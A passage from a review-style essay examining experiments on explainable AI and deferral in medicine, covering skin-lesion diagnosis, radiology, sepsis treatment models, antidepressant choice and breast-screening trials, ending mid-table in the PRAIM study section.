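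A more serious problem is that every dermatologist first diagnosed the images with the predictions alone, then diagnosed the same images in the same order with explanations at least two weeks later. Any benefit from practice or remembering an image would therefore look like a benefit from explanations. Chanda and colleagues accept that the first round may have influenced the second, but cite research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That research used X-rays and similar images, and people can improve with practice even if they don't recognise any of the images. A better design would show explanations first to half the participants, chosen at random.

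The study also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. With a bare prediction, the dermatologists paused on an average of 14.2 points in the image when they agreed with the model and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. They seem to have examined the image more closely when they disagreed with the model, whether or not they had an explanation. But on images where the model was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference in eye movements between the rounds with and without explanations.

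The setting favoured the model. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on the image set that the 48 study images came from, but only 76.9% on images from another clinic, where its advice would have been less useful. Half the study images showed melanoma, while most moles that dermatologists examine are harmless.

### Four displays for lay people and doctors

Neither skin study compared different kinds of explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did, in a much larger experiment. This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who tested written medical reasoning. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The detailed figures below come from the preprint.

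The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The basic display showed only the model's prediction and confidence. Each of the others added either a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI language model that can read images. The researchers used GPT-4V only to give reasons for whatever the diagnostic model had predicted.

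In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether 12 images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. For each participant, the model was right on ten images and wrong on two. Overall, AI raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in accuracy with each display, in percentage points.

| | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
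| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people follow the model more often without helping them recognise its errors. Written explanations did best overall only because the model was right on five images out of six. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone with any model that was right less than about 58% of the time.

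The quality of the text mattered little. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and even among the ones rated poor, written explanations gave lay people a larger gain than heat maps did when the model's prediction was correct. In one case, the model mistook an unusual harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, so the reason would have sounded convincing to someone who didn't know that some harmless moles are also asymmetrical.

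In the second experiment, the task was harder: 153 primary care physicians each typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images. The images covered 34 skin conditions in all. Before seeing the AI's answer, physicians put the right diagnosis first on 11.5% of images and included it among their three on 16.1%. With AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

The bare prediction raised first-choice accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four displays. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a news article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that clinicians "performed best" with a prediction alone. This is true of the averages, but the difference of 8.1 points was not significant (p = 0.268). The 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the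 bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of the written explanation, so the experiment does not show which of the two displays is better for physicians.

Written explanations did appear to bring physicians' confidence more in line with their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations. This could matter for safety even if a doctor's first answer is no better, because a doctor whose confidence follows her accuracy is more likely to ask for a second opinion when she needs one.

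### Whether the physicians resisted wrong advice

Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians, unlike lay people, resisted the model's errors. Zewe likewise writes that clinicians "caught AI errors". The evidence is that wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. The estimated effects were between 0 and 2.1 points, and none was significant.

However, wrong advice can reduce accuracy only on images that the physician would otherwise have got right, and there were very few of those. The 153 physicians received wrong advice on about 380 images in total. If their unaided accuracy on these images was 11.5%, as it was on the rest, they began with about 44 correct first choices, spread over four displays. Lay people began at about 70% and lost 15 to 21 points, or between a fifth and a third of their correct answers. If physicians had lost the same proportion, their accuracy would have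 fallen by only 2 to 4 points, or roughly 9 to 13 answers, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

Accuracy also can't show what happened on the other 340 or so images. Suppose a patient has psoriasis, and a physician first diagnoses eczema but then follows the model's suggestion and switches to ringworm. Her accuracy is the same because both answers were wrong. To measure resistance, the researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis.

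The physicians also left much of the model's correct advice unused. Their final answers ranked the right diagnosis first on about 33% of images, although the model was right on about 79%. They included the right diagnosis among their three answers on about 60%, so they often seem to have added the model's suggestion below their own. This caution may be sensible if a doctor doesn't know how good the model is. But a doctor who gives all advice little weight will resist wrong advice even without recognising that it is wrong.

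The study also classified participants as "deferential" if they got wrong every image that the model got wrong. This measure has a similar flaw. A physician who ignored the model completely and was right 11.5% of the time would miss two such images, and so be classified as deferential, 78% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice, and concluded that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. They may be right, but the definition alone would produce some of this pattern. A lay person with 60% accuracy has a 16% chance of missing two images unaided, compared with 4% for someone with 80% accuracy.

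Better evidence that expertise protects people comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and the task's difficulty can't explain the difference. But this shows only that physicians followed the model less, not that they were better at telling good advice from bad.

### Experiments in radiology and other fields

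Other experiments are less reassuring about doctors. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) tested 220 physicians from radiology, internal medicine and emergency medicine on chest X-rays. The researchers wrote the AI's advice so they could control when it was wrong. Half the explanations were local, marking the part of the X-ray behind the advice, and the rest were global, showing a typical image of the suggested disease for comparison. Each physician saw only one kind.

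Physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones when the AI's advice was correct, but only 23.6% and 26.1% when it was incorrect. Local explanations thus led to higher accuracy than global ones only when the advice was correct. The experiment had no group that received predictions without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none. But the low accuracy with incorrect advice suggests that medical training doesn't reliably protect physicians from it.

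Physicians also spent less time considering advice that came with local explanations, and accepted it more readily whether it was right or wrong. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they said the AI was or how confident they felt, so questionnaires alone would have missed this effect. In the first skin study, they would also have missed the weak effect on accuracy, which rose much less than trust.

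The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from a study of radiologists working with a language model. Spitzer and colleagues (2026), who first released the study as *The Effect of Medical Explanations from Large Language Models on Diagnostic Accuracy in Radiology*, collected 2,020 assessments of patient cases with images. They randomly assigned radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output: a diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning for a single diagnosis.

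In the preprint, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI, by 9.7% compared with the list of possible diagnoses, and by 7.2% compared with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.040). Accuracy was therefore lower with the list than with the diagnosis alone, even though the list gave more information. Different radiologists saw each kind of output, so practice can't explain the result, as it might in the skin studies. Spitzer and colleagues think that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's mistakes. A radiologist can check each step against the image even if, as the tests of written reasoning suggest, the steps do not show how the model reached its answer. However, the difference between reasoning and the diagnosis alone is only just significant and was one of several comparisons, so the experiment needs repeating.

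Nicolson and colleagues tested only 10 sonographers on estimating foetal age. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 with the model's predictions and 14.3 when explanations were added. The predictions therefore account for 7.8 days of the 9.2-day reduction. The further 1.4-day reduction with explanations was not statistically significant and may partly reflect practice. The effect of explanations varied widely between sonographers, and some did worse with them than without them. A hospital that measured only its staff's average error could miss this.

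Rezaeian and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy in Breast Cancer*, gave 28 clinicians increasing amounts of explanation. More explanation did not consistently improve their trust or their diagnoses. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it does not support the idea that developers can make a system safer just by adding detail to its explanations.

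These experiments differ in too many ways to show which kind of explanation is best. Spitzer's radiologists and the experienced dermatologists in the first skin study had the expertise to check the reasoning they read, while the lay people in Xu's experiment did not. This fits the idea that an explanation helps people reject errors only if it contains a claim they can check. None of these experiments tested that idea directly. A direct test would require giving the same explanations, for both right and wrong predictions, to people of different skill on a task they could all do reasonably well.

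### Advice before or after the clinician's own judgement

Many researchers suggest that clinicians should make their own diagnosis before they see the model's, though the evidence for this is weaker than the argument for it. The argument is that someone who sees the advice first may look only for signs that support it.

In both experiments, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to diagnose each image alone and then reconsider it with AI, or to diagnose it with AI and then reconsider it with the AI hidden. Among lay people, final accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, differing by 0.5 points. Among physicians it differed by 2.0 points, but the confidence interval ran from 9.1 points in one direction to 5.0 in the other, so the order could still have a substantial effect.

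The paper nevertheless recommends that clinicians judge first, mainly because showing advice first increased the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points and was not significant for any single display. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, with written explanations. But each of the eight combinations of display and order had only about 19 of the 153 physicians, so this increase amounts to about four people.

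*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) reports a trial with 70 clinicians that compared showing them a language model's opinion before and after they gave their own. The clinician and the model each diagnosed written cases, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians who used conventional reference sources scored 75%, and the model alone scored 90%.

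Relying more on a model that accurate should help on average. The formula from the first section shows how the order could matter with a weaker model. Suppose that seeing advice first raises the share of disagreements in which a clinician follows the model from 60% to 70%. If the model is right in 80% of their disagreements, her accuracy in those cases rises from 56% to 62%. If it is right in only 40%, her accuracy falls from 48% to 46%. An experiment with an accurate model can therefore make showing advice first look harmless, even if it would do harm in cases where the model is weak. A good deferral rule defers those same cases, so the order probably matters more for deferred cases than for ordinary ones.

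Asking clinicians to judge first also gives the hospital a record of what each clinician would have decided without AI, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. Learning to defer requires this record as training data, and an audit requires it to detect over-reliance. However, asking clinicians to judge first adds time to every case. The order also affects the model if it can read the clinician's answer. In the trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, a language model that answered second often repeated the clinician's diagnoses. To get an independent second opinion, the hospital would have to hide each party's first answer from the other.

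### Why counting positive studies misleads

Counting the studies that found an improvement in trust or decisions can mislead readers about whether explanations work, because the count depends heavily on the size of each study. In the two parts of the eye-tracking study, explanations raised accuracy by 3.2 points among 51 dermatologists and by 2.3 points among 25. Only the first gain was significant, so counting significant results would give one success and one failure, although the gains were similar.

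The two melanoma studies would also count as one failure and one success. A rough calculation from their published averages and p-values, with more weight on the more precise study, gives an average gain of about 1.7 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.3 to 3.1). These data fit a small benefit better than a disagreement between studies. But explanations came after practice in both studies, and averaging can't remove any bias that this order introduced.

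A count of successful studies can also include gains that came from the predictions rather than the explanations. In the first melanoma study, clinicians improved by 6.1 points when given predictions, and by 7.0 points in total when also given explanations. A study that compared only clinicians working alone with clinicians given both would count as a clear success for explanations.

Results on trust are even harder to tally, because more trust is not always better. The first melanoma study would count as positive for trust, but its participants agreed somewhat more often with the model's mistakes.

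Researchers also choose how often the model is wrong, and this choice can determine whether a study counts as positive. In Xu's experiment with lay people, the model erred on a sixth of the images, and written explanations had the best overall result. Jabbour and colleagues took half of their AI predictions from biased models, and averaged across the two halves, accuracy fell both with and without heat maps. To apply either result to its own model, a hospital would need to know the model's error rate and the separate effects of right and wrong predictions, which both studies reported.

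## Experiments on explanations in treatment decisions

Researchers who test diagnostic advice can count wrong predictions because they know each patient's diagnosis. A biopsy, for example, can show whether a mole was a melanoma. For treatment advice, they usually don't know the right answer because they can't observe what would have happened under a different treatment. If a patient dies after a doctor gives him a litre of fluid, the record doesn't show whether half a litre would have saved him.

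Comparing patients who received different treatments helps only if they were otherwise alike, and they often aren't, because doctors tend to give the strongest treatment to the sickest people. Researchers therefore ask instead whether experts approve of a decision, record whether the doctor followed the advice, or estimate from past records how patients would have fared. Of these, only expert approval measures whether an individual doctor's decision was correct, though the experts may all be wrong.

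Most of the evidence on working with AI concerns diagnosis. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 covered diagnosis and 26 covered treatment. The review classed 23 of the treatment studies as positive and the other 3 as neutral. But only 4 of the 26 measured effectiveness by patients' outcomes, and 16 counted factors such as perceived usefulness, workload or trust as part of effectiveness, so this tally is weak evidence that treatment improved.

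### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

The best-known treatment model is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues introduced in 2018 to recommend doses for patients with sepsis. Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that organs fail. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) describes the traditional treatment, in which doctors give fluid into a vein until it stops helping and then add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluid and vasopressors.

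The model learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works. The developers divided each record into four-hour blocks and clustered the blocks into 750 "states", groups of patients with similar vital signs and laboratory results. They grouped treatments into 25 options by combining five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The model receives a reward when a patient survives and a penalty when one dies, on a scale from −100 to 100. It uses these to look for the option with the highest expected reward in each state, a method called reinforcement learning.

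Suppose 60% of past patients who received extra fluid in one state moved to a state with a value of 70, and the other 40% moved to a state with a value of 20. The value of extra fluid in the first state is then 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. In simplified form, the value of option *a* in state *s* is *Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′)*V*(*s*′), where *P*(*s*′) is the chance of moving to state *s*′ and *V*(*s*′) is the value of the best option there. For every patient in a given state, the model recommends the option with the highest value.

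Sivaraman and colleagues call these states "memoryless". Two patients with the same readings get the same advice even if one is improving and the other is getting worse, unless the readings reflect the difference.

### Scoring the advice on past records

A rule for choosing doses is called a policy. Developers can't look up how patients fared under the AI Clinician's policy, because doctors often gave other doses. Instead, they try to estimate the policy's results with *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data from patients who happened to receive the doses the policy would have chosen.

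The usual method is weighted importance sampling. For each four-hour block, it divides the probability that the policy would choose the recorded dose by the share of doctors who chose that dose in the same state. A patient's weight *w* is the product of these ratios, and the policy's estimated value is Σ*wR* / Σ*w*, where *R* is the patient's reward.

In an invented example, 100 patients are in the same state, with one block each. Doctors gave 20 of them a low dose, and 18 survived. They gave the other 80 a high dose, and 60 survived. Under a policy that always chooses the low dose, each of the 20 low-dose patients has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and everyone else has a weight of 0. With rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, the policy's value is 80, compared with 56 for the doctors' choices.

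The low dose might not have caused any of the 24-point advantage. Perhaps the doctors gave it to patients who had warm skin and seemed alert, and nobody entered those signs in the record. If the dose made no difference to survival, giving everyone the low dose would leave the value at 56.

Long hospital stays are also a problem because few patients will have received the recommended dose throughout. For example, a five-day record has 30 blocks. If doctors gave the recommended dose in 90% of blocks, independently from one block to the next, only about 4% of patients with five-day records would have received it in every block. Developers can give a little weight to patients whose treatment partly matched the recommendations, but a small and possibly unusual group may still largely determine the score.

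The original AI Clinician scored between 80 and 90. Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt it with newer records, and their version scored 83.8. They report that critics objected to recommendations that often differ from bedside clinicians' understanding of good care, and they link this to possible bias in how the evaluation weights patients' outcomes. Newer models use neural networks but rely on the same kind of evaluation, so their scores don't resolve this concern.

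*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) proposes a new evaluation method and rewards that include signs from treatment guidelines as well as deaths. These rewards give the model more information about each patient, but they also favour treatment that fits the guidelines, which makes it harder to learn whether departing from the guidelines would help.

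Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, point out in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* that a system meant to improve on current care will sometimes have to differ from it. Disagreement with doctors therefore does not prove that a model is wrong. This answers the objection about unusual doses but not the one about the scoring, because the past records can't reliably show which unusual doses are improvements.

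A model can also score well on average but give poor advice for some patients. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated a newer model on 6,928 patients. Its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). But it scored 1.43 points lower than the doctors' decisions among patients whose plausible treatments differed widely, and 2.98 points lower among patients with abnormal results in at least five body systems. Either deficit could be due to chance, but in both groups the model did significantly worse, relative to doctors, than it did with other patients. Severity alone does not explain the drop, because the policy scored 2.37 points higher than the doctors' decisions among the most severely ill patients, close to the overall result.

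### How far advice moves a dose

Nagendran and colleagues tested how the AI Clinician's advice affects prescribing. They showed 86 intensive care doctors the records of patients with sepsis and asked them to choose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor. Each doctor saw some patients with no extra information, some with the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, some with the AI's advice, and some with the advice and an explanation. The table shows how far the average dose differed from the dose other participants chose for the same patient with no extra information.

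| Information shown | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI advice | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI advice with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed doses significantly, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. The figures give only the size of the change, not its direction, so random differences between groups of doctors would make them positive even if the information had no effect. That is probably why the 70 ml difference when doctors saw other doctors' doses was not significant.

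The study measured only the influence on doctors' doses, so it can't show whether the new doses were better. It also tested a weak kind of explanation. The screen listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for her assigned state. This list explains why the model grouped the patient with certain others, but not why more fluid would help her. Some participants said the listed measurements made little physiological sense. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the advice.

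Explanations in clinical language may persuade clinicians more than charts alone. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They made decisions before and after seeing a model's result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with both the chart and a clinical interpretation. Acceptance was highest with the clinical interpretation. Average usability ratings rose from 60 out of 100 for the result alone to 69 with the SHAP chart and 73 with the added interpretation.

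Trust, satisfaction and usability all correlated with acceptance, but acceptance does not measure whether decisions were correct. As with diagnosis, greater acceptance helps patients only if the model's advice is usually better than the clinician's own choice when the two disagree.

### Explanations and wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) measured whether 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose the right antidepressants for invented patients. They judged the choices against the opinions of five specialists, who had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). The researchers simulated the model and made its top recommendation right in eight cases and wrong in four. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, a poor choice for a patient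 with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice. The table shows their scores with it.

| Explanation shown | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The placebo explanation was only a statement that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes. A psychiatrist could check the prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia, against the patient's history.

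Averaged over all the explanations, wrong advice lowered the score by 0.058. Right advice raised it by 0.027, but that gain could be due to chance. If both effects are real, such advice helps on average only when it is right more than about 68% of the time. The respiratory failure trial by Jabbour and colleagues had a similar break-even point. Its simulated model was right two-thirds of the time, and clinicians scored almost exactly the same with it as without it.

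Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse, because clinicians scored significantly lower than with no advice only when they saw wrong advice with the patient's features. However, isolating the effect of the explanation requires comparing that score (0.262) with the score for wrong advice alone (0.298), and the difference was not significant. The experiment shows that none of the explanations reliably protected clinicians from wrong advice, but not that listing features made them more vulnerable. Scores with wrong advice fell least when clinicians saw prescribing rules, as we would expect if checkable reasons help, but this difference could also be due to chance.

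Clinicians also did not follow much of the correct advice. They would have scored 0.667 by always following the top recommendation, well above their actual average. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it.

Festor and colleagues had 38 intensive care doctors treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a task closer to real work than reading vignettes. The ward had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers. Each doctor chose doses, saw an AI recommendation with four explanations, and could then change the prescription. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were for extreme doses that the researchers had designed to be dangerous.

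The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to give the doses automatically. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe advice also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Doctors let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations stand, and in about 6 of those cases they didn't ask for a senior opinion either. Less extreme errors would probably be harder to catch. These figures are better evidence on safety than dose shifts because they distinguish rejecting bad advice from rejecting advice in general.

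A doctor could stop an unsafe recommendation and still be influenced by it, for example by prescribing a higher dose than she had first intended. Doctors changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. However, the unsafe recommended doses were further from the doctors' own. As a share of that distance, the influence of safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly.

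Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, examined whether the explanations helped doctors recognise the unsafe doses. Eye-tracking data were available for 19 of the 38 doctors. Their gaze paused on the AI screen an average of 962 times with unsafe advice and 704 times with safe advice. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. Festor and colleagues also found that the doctors didn't look back at the monitor or the chart significantly more often after unsafe advice. The doctors seem to have recognised dangerous doses mainly from their own knowledge.

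However, the researchers used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so the explanations couldn't reveal a fault in the model's reasoning, although a careful reader might have noticed that they didn't fit the dose. A fairer test would change the explanation along with the advice. The doctors rated the explanations highly for usefulness, at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings did not match how much they had looked at the explanations.

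### Following part of the advice

Treatment advice often has several parts, and a doctor can accept some of them and change others. Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they chose treatments for four patients from past records, three of them with advice from the rebuilt AI Clinician. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from common practice. One patient was a 76-year-old woman on a ventilator with low blood pressure. The model recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluid, while her actual doctor had given more fluid and left the vasopressor unchanged.

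Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and others relied on at least part of it every time. A third group considered each recommendation and either accepted or overrode it. The fourth group "negotiated" by choosing which parts to follow, adjust or delay. With this patient, a negotiating doctor might give fluid first and raise the vasopressor dose only if her blood pressure stayed low.

In one study, clinicians rated the AI's usefulness 0.83 points higher on a seven-point scale when they saw a feature chart than when they saw the recommendation alone. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so familiarity may account for some of the increase. Explanations did not appear to change how often clinicians' choices matched the AI's. The study measured only acceptance and attitudes, because nobody knew which treatment was best.

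In their 2026 experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues tested the quality of decisions made with such advice. They gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex sepsis cases each, with 14 to 16 possible plans per case. Five specialists had rated every plan, and a decision counted as optimal if the chosen plan had the highest rating for that case. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice, which the physician saw on all but one case. The last column gives the estimated result if physicians had always followed the advice.

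| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given one recommendation did significantly better than those told what to avoid, although the researchers had thought that less prescriptive advice might protect doctors' own reasoning. The physicians given one recommendation also did far better than the advice itself. Their 9-point advantage over physicians given no advice, the more important comparison for a hospital, was not significant (p = 0.077).

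With a single recommendation, physicians chose exactly the recommended plan 27% of the time, compared with 8% for unaided physicians, and the increase was similar whether the advice was good or poor. However, the quality of the advice made a difference to how often they chose a neighbouring plan, such as the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor instead of none. When the advice was poor, 39% of decisions were neighbouring plans, compared with 26% without AI (p = 0.09). When it was good, the share fell from 49% without AI to 21% with it. With poor advice, neighbouring plans were also much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

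Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians adapted weak advice into better plans, probably because it made them reconsider the case. This is plausible, but a small adjustment works only if the best plan is close to the recommended one, as it seems to have been in several of these six cases. If a model recommended a very wrong dose, a small adjustment would still leave the patient with a bad plan. The experiment also varied the form of the advice rather than the reasons given for it, so it can't show whether an explanation would help physicians adapt the advice.

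### What deferral would mean for treatment

When a diagnostic system defers, the image can wait for a radiologist, but a patient with sepsis will receive some treatment in the next hour whatever the system does, because leaving the pumps at their current rate is also a treatment decision. Deferral in this setting would mean *abstention*, in which the system gives no recommendation and the clinician chooses the dose.

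Chow's rule requires the probability that the model is right, and learning to defer requires the probability that the clinician is right. Neither is available when nobody knows what would have happened on the dose the patient didn't receive. A developer could instead use estimated values and have the model abstain unless its dose appears clearly better than the usual one. But those estimates come from the same past records as the model's advice, so unrecorded differences between patients could bias both the advice and the deferral rule.

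A simpler rule would abstain when too few similar patients have received a treatment. The interface that Sivaraman and colleagues built for the AI Clinician uses a similar rule, estimating the value of a dose only when the records contain more than five instances of clinicians giving it to patients in the same state. This excludes individual doses but does not withhold advice for a whole patient, because the model can still recommend the best of the remaining doses.

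Five or six instances are also very little evidence. If one of six patients died, the 95% confidence interval for the death rate runs from about 0.4% to 64%. The newer model in the 2026 study has a similar weakness. It finds the 100 most similar past cases, groups them by which of 12 treatments they received, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Each treatment has about eight cases on average, so a single death changes its estimated rate by about 12 percentage points. If four treatments each had eight cases and a true death rate of 20%, there would be a 52% chance that at least one showed no deaths. The model would then recommend a treatment with no recorded deaths, even though it is no better than the others.

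A system could also abstain when several very different treatments look plausible, since the newer model did worse in those cases. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest flagging such cases and presenting the advice differently. Withholding it altogether would leave clinicians without help in the cases where they most want it. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) found that critical care clinicians were more bothered by AI input on straightforward decisions, such as whether to give fluids and vasopressors for low blood pressure, than on decisions that leave more room for judgement. A system that gave advice only when its evidence was strong might therefore give most of it on the decisions where doctors least want it.

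The 2026 experiment gives some reason not to withhold advice in complex cases, because physicians who saw one recommendation did at least as well on average as those who saw none. But it did not test abstention, since the cases without advice appeared at random and without a message that the model lacked evidence. The Serengeti experiment suggests that such a message could itself change people's decisions.

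The system could show what other doctors have done for similar patients instead of making a recommendation, which would avoid having to estimate which treatment is best. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, seeing that peers agreed on an action led many clinicians to question their first choice. But in the 2023 dosing experiment, showing clinicians other doctors' doses had no significant effect on prescriptions.

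Doctors can also defer to one another. In the simulated ward, doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, 57% after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. Junior doctors asked much more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%). Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors should perhaps use some of these tools only when they can reach a senior colleague. Two junior doctors first stopped an unsafe recommendation, then accepted it after the nurse argued for it.

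## Trials and real-world studies of deferral in breast screening

Deferral suits breast screening better than sepsis treatment because most screening exams are normal and a programme eventually learns whether a woman it cleared had cancer. Four recent studies tested deferral, or something close to it, on a total of about 600,000 women in routine screening.

### Double reading, recall and interval cancer

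Most organised European programmes, like the UK's, use double reading. If the two radiologists disagree, or if both see something suspicious, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually decides, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. If the mammogram still looks suspicious, the programme *recalls* the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound. Most recalled women do not have cancer; in the German study described below, about 15% did.

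An *interval cancer* is a breast cancer diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial described below, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that these cancers are typically more aggressive and that their frequency is a central measure of how well screening works.

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a woman is told her screening mammogram was normal, are a better measure of safety than the number of cancers found at screening. That number can rise through *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms, which does not help patients.

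The interval cancer rate also has weaknesses as a measure. Some interval cancers grow so fast that nobody could have seen them on the earlier mammogram, and some missed cancers grow so slowly that they are found only at the next screening. Interval cancers are also rare, at fewer than 2 per 1,000 women in the Swedish trial, so a study needs tens of thousands of women, as well as about two years of follow-up.

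The studies below run from software that could only add a further review to software that can report a mammogram as normal by itself.

### GEMINI: a further review after double reading

GEMINI, which de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, covered 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area of Scotland. Two radiologists or other trained readers read every mammogram without seeing the software's output. If they cleared a woman whom the software had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers looked again, with the suspicious regions outlined. The senior readers reviewed 1,345 exams this way, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. Arbitration had already cleared four of those 11 women.

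The senior readers rejected 96% of the software's suggestions, most of them within 30 seconds. Their most common reason was that the area looked the same on the woman's previous mammogram, which the software did not take into account.

This part of the study added work and did not involve deferral. De Vries and colleagues simulated deferral separately, with the software replacing the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy. They calculated that this rule, combined with the extra reviews, would find 10.4% more cancers than double reading, with about the same number of recalls and up to 31% fewer readings.

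The saving is 31% if one person does each extra review, but 19% if three people do. Roy, Sossavi and Molière similarly warn in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that replacing the second radiologist with software may simply move work to arbitration.

In the simulation, the replacement rule alone kept all 106 cancers that double reading had found. With so few cancers, a true loss of up to about 3% is still plausible. The simulation also assumes that the first reader works just as carefully when she knows that only software will check her work. The software could not process another 1,260 exams, about one in ten, because they fell outside its intended use, so a hospital would still need two people to read those.

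### PRAIM: tags and alerts in routine screening

The German study PRAIM put the decision referral approach of Leibig and colleagues into daily use. The main difference was that two radiologists still read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports results from 461,818 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used software from Vara, the company behind the earlier study. The other 201,079 women formed the control group.

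The software tagged the exams it rated least suspicious, 57% of the total, as "normal" in the worklist. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it had a safety net like the one in the earlier study. If a radiologist judged one of these exams unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and she could change her answer or keep it. The remaining exams had neither a tag nor an alert.

| Safety net in the AI group | Number |
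|---|---|
| Exams rated highly suspicious by the software | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown after a radiologist had judged the exam unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Alerts accepted | 1,077 |
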